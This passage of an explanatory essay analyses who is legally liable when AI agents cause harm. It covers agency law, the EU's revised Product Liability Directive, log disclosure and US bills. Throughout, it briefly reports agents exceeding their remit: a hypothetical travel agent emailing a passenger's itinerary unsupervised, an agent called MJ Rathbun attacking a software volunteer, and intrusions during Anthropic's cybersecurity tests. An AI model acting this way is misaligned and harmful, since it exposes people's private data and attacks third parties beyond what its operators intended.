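The statute creates no new claim, so the passenger would still have to prove negligence or another ground for liability. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The firm could not argue that the agent had decided for itself to send the itineraries, but it could present tests suggesting that the developer's training contributed to the agent's action. The developer could respond by pointing to the firm's prompt.

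A defendant may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which nearly restates the barred argument. Courts will have to decide when to allow it, particularly for unusual behavior such as MJ Rathbun's attack on a software volunteer.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

If agency law applied, the firm would be liable for the email, because a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, is generally liable for what the agent does within its authority. Air Canada's argument got this rule backward, because even if its chatbot had been a legal agent, the airline would normally have been liable for what it told customers.

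An AI agent is probably not an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. Under that definition, agency arises when a principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent also assents. A language model can generate the words "I agree", but it is not a legal person and cannot take on legal duties.

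Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. Agents may have information that their principals lack, they must judge how far their authority extends, and they may not be loyal. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may pass tasks to other agents. The organizer's request for "the whole group's bookings" was just as incomplete, and a human travel agent might have noticed that it was.

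People usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may not work for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale. The travel firm cannot motivate its agent with a bonus, and the agent sent all nine itineraries before a supervisor could have looked at them.

An ordinary agency relationship has two parties, but an AI agent also has a developer. Krook describes the developer as a third person in the relationship, whose training and system prompts limit what the agent will do for its user. A human travel agent, by contrast, does not work under confidential instructions from the college that trained them. Even if courts treated the firm as the principal, agency law would offer little guidance on the developer's share of the liability.

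### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies first sell or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 rules still govern earlier products, including the travel firm's agent, which was already in use on November 12. Suppose instead that the firm launches the same agent in January 2027 and it sends the same email.

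The passenger would first have to show damage that the directive covers. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the property or data is used for professional purposes. Revealing someone's flight and hotel is none of these. If the organizer used the itinerary to find and injure the passenger, the passenger could have a claim, since a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Otherwise the passenger would do better to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves intact.

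If the law covered the kind of damage suffered, the passenger would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can keep learning, and how connected products may affect it.

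The travel firm would count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The model is probably a component of the agent, so the model's developer would also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The directive may also partly fill the AI Act's gap for toolmakers, since a company that supplies a defective tool could be liable as a component manufacturer.

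The maker of a component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer would therefore point to the sentence about staff and the unsupervised email tool. The invented reruns would support this defense, because removing the sentence prevented most of the disclosures. The firm could reply that a safe model would not have sent the email without confirmation, whatever the prompt.

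A manufacturer can normally also avoid liability if the defect probably arose after the product's launch. This defense fails if the defect came from software still within the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer also has control if it consents to another company's updates. The firm could therefore be liable for a defect it did not introduce and cannot see if it lets the developer replace the model or rewrite the vendor system message.

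Manufacturers also have a defense if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries can restrict this defense. It might cover a rare behavior caused by some obscure feature of training, but it would not cover a tendency that appears in 60% of test runs.

### How missing logs could count against a defendant

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets used in the case. So a developer could not withhold its system message from the court just by calling it confidential. But the duty to disclose applies to defendants, so a passenger who wants to see the message has a reason to sue the developer as well as the firm.

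The consequences for the travel firm depend on why a log is unavailable.

| The firm's position | Probable consequence |
|---|---|
| It has the log and discloses it | The passenger must prove the claim, but the court may still help if the proof is too difficult |
| It has the log and does not disclose it | The court presumes that the agent was defective |
| It never kept the log, or has deleted it | Failure to disclose may not apply, but the court may presume a defect or causation on the ground of difficulty |

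A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still has excessive difficulty proving them after any disclosure of evidence. This applies in particular when the difficulty comes from technical or scientific complexity. A case in which the developer holds the AI agent's weights and the deployer has lost the prompt seems a strong candidate for this presumption. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

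The bottom row of the table is the least certain, because the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A firm would still be unwise to avoid the duty by recording nothing, because it would need evidence to rebut any of these presumptions. If it had kept the full prompt, the model version and the booking records as they stood at the time, it could rerun the agent and perhaps show that the presumed defect did not cause the email. If its log named only the tool and the time, it could do little more than deny the claim.

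Deleting logs early is risky for the same reason. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. In most cases the right to compensation expires ten years after the product's launch. The AI Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, so a company that deletes its logs as soon as it may could have to defend itself years later without them.

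### Sharing the bill between companies

If the firm and the developer are both liable under the directive, a court can hold them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person may collect the full amount from either one. Suppose the passenger's injuries cost €100,000 and national law would assign 70% of that to the firm. The passenger could collect everything from the developer, which could then seek €70,000 from the firm. If the firm had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear the whole loss.

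The passenger therefore doesn't need to know how much each layer contributed. Detailed causal tests may matter most later, when the companies dispute how to split the loss between them. But a contract can make those tests irrelevant. The developer's standard terms might limit what it owes the firm to a year's fees. They might also require the firm to cover the developer's losses (an indemnity), and the firm could then end up paying all €100,000, however badly the developer had trained the model.

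Such terms cannot limit what either company owes an injured person under the directive. They can still determine who finally pays, and a small firm that depends on one model has little power to negotiate them. If the software supplier is the small company instead, the directive prevents a manufacturer that has agreed to waive its claim over defective software from pursuing the supplier later.

A firm can also use a contract to secure evidence. The travel firm could ask for notice of changes to the model, a fingerprint of the vendor system message, and the right to rerun old model versions after an incident. If a firm accepts the developer's indemnity clause without any of these, it would be promising to pay for faults it has no way to find.

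### The American position

Congress has not passed a law that allocates liability for AI agents, so claimants depend mainly on state law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but experts warn that existing law may not cover agents that go rogue. Eastland (2026) expects the policy to lead to conflicts over who pays, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

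Several members of Congress want to settle liability by statute. In late September, Senator Josh Hawley called for making technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on hacking by agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act to help outsiders sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee has published a summary of a product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model bill for legislators to adopt.

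All of these are proposals, as is the SAFE AI Act.

| Proposal | What it would do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Class AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim | Bill |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents, in civil and criminal law | Bill |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm | Draft |
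| SAFE AI Act | Make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, and exempt deployers, users and toolmakers | Model text |

Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. States could adopt stronger protections than the Act's, which Rep. Sara Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) call the bill's liability rules ambitious but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

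Much would depend on what "unintended" refers to. Nobody meant to reveal the absent passenger's location, but the organizer did mean the agent to send the whole group's bookings. If the word refers to what the person giving the instructions meant the agent to do, the developer could argue that the agent did what it was told. If it refers to the result, the developer might have to pay for a disclosure that came mainly from the firm's own prompt and records.

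The Hawley–Murphy bill would raise fewer such questions in cases like the intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had trained and configured the models and set their tasks, so there was no separate deployer or user to share the liability.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Their claims included product liability and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. The allegations concern what ChatGPT told a user, not actions by an agent. The case may also reveal little about how courts would divide liability between a developer and a separate deployer, because OpenAI both trains ChatGPT's models and runs the service.

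### Who should bear the loss?

Lawmakers can choose between strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and liability based on fault. They can also leave companies to divide liability by contract. The choice affects who prevents harm, who must produce evidence and whether the injured person gets paid.

| Approach | Preventing the harm | Evidence | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Works well if the liable company can fix the cause | The claimant need not show what a careful company would have done, but must still link the harm to the product or action | Reliable if the law makes a solvent or insured company liable |
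| Fault-based liability | Gives everyone a reason to take ordinary care | The claimant must prove carelessness, often from the defendant's own records | Fails if the careless party has no money |
| Contract | Can place the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply | Companies can agree on logs and access in advance | Covers only the parties, and often only up to a limit |

Who can prevent a harm most cheaply may depend on how many companies use the same model. Suppose a check on recipients costs each travel firm €5,000, and the developer could prevent the same disclosures by retraining its model for €2 million. If 1,000 firms use the model, their checks would cost €5 million, so retraining is cheaper. If 100 firms use it, the checks would cost €500,000, so the firms should install them. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that developers are better placed to handle some risks, such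 as a model reproducing sensitive training data, because otherwise every company that builds on the model would have to add its own safeguard.

If only developers were strictly liable, deployers would have less reason to be careful. A travel firm that knew the developer would pay for every misdirected document might not spend €5,000 on a check. The Future of Life Institute's model bill reduces this problem by leaving negligence law in place, so people could still sue a careless deployer. But fault-based liability alone would do little about faults in training, because the people harmed would rarely have the evidence to prove them.

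For the misdirected itinerary, it would make sense for the passenger to recover damages from the travel firm without having to prove that it was careless, because the firm chose to let the agent send email unsupervised and it holds the log. The firm should then be able to recover part of the cost from the developer if tests traced part of the problem to training. A contract should not take away that right for faults only the developer could have found.

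The same arrangement would help Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, less. The agent's operator was a private person who stayed anonymous and may not have had the money to pay damages. The companies that supplied its models could pay, but making them liable for everything an individual's agent does would also make them responsible for a personality file they did not write.
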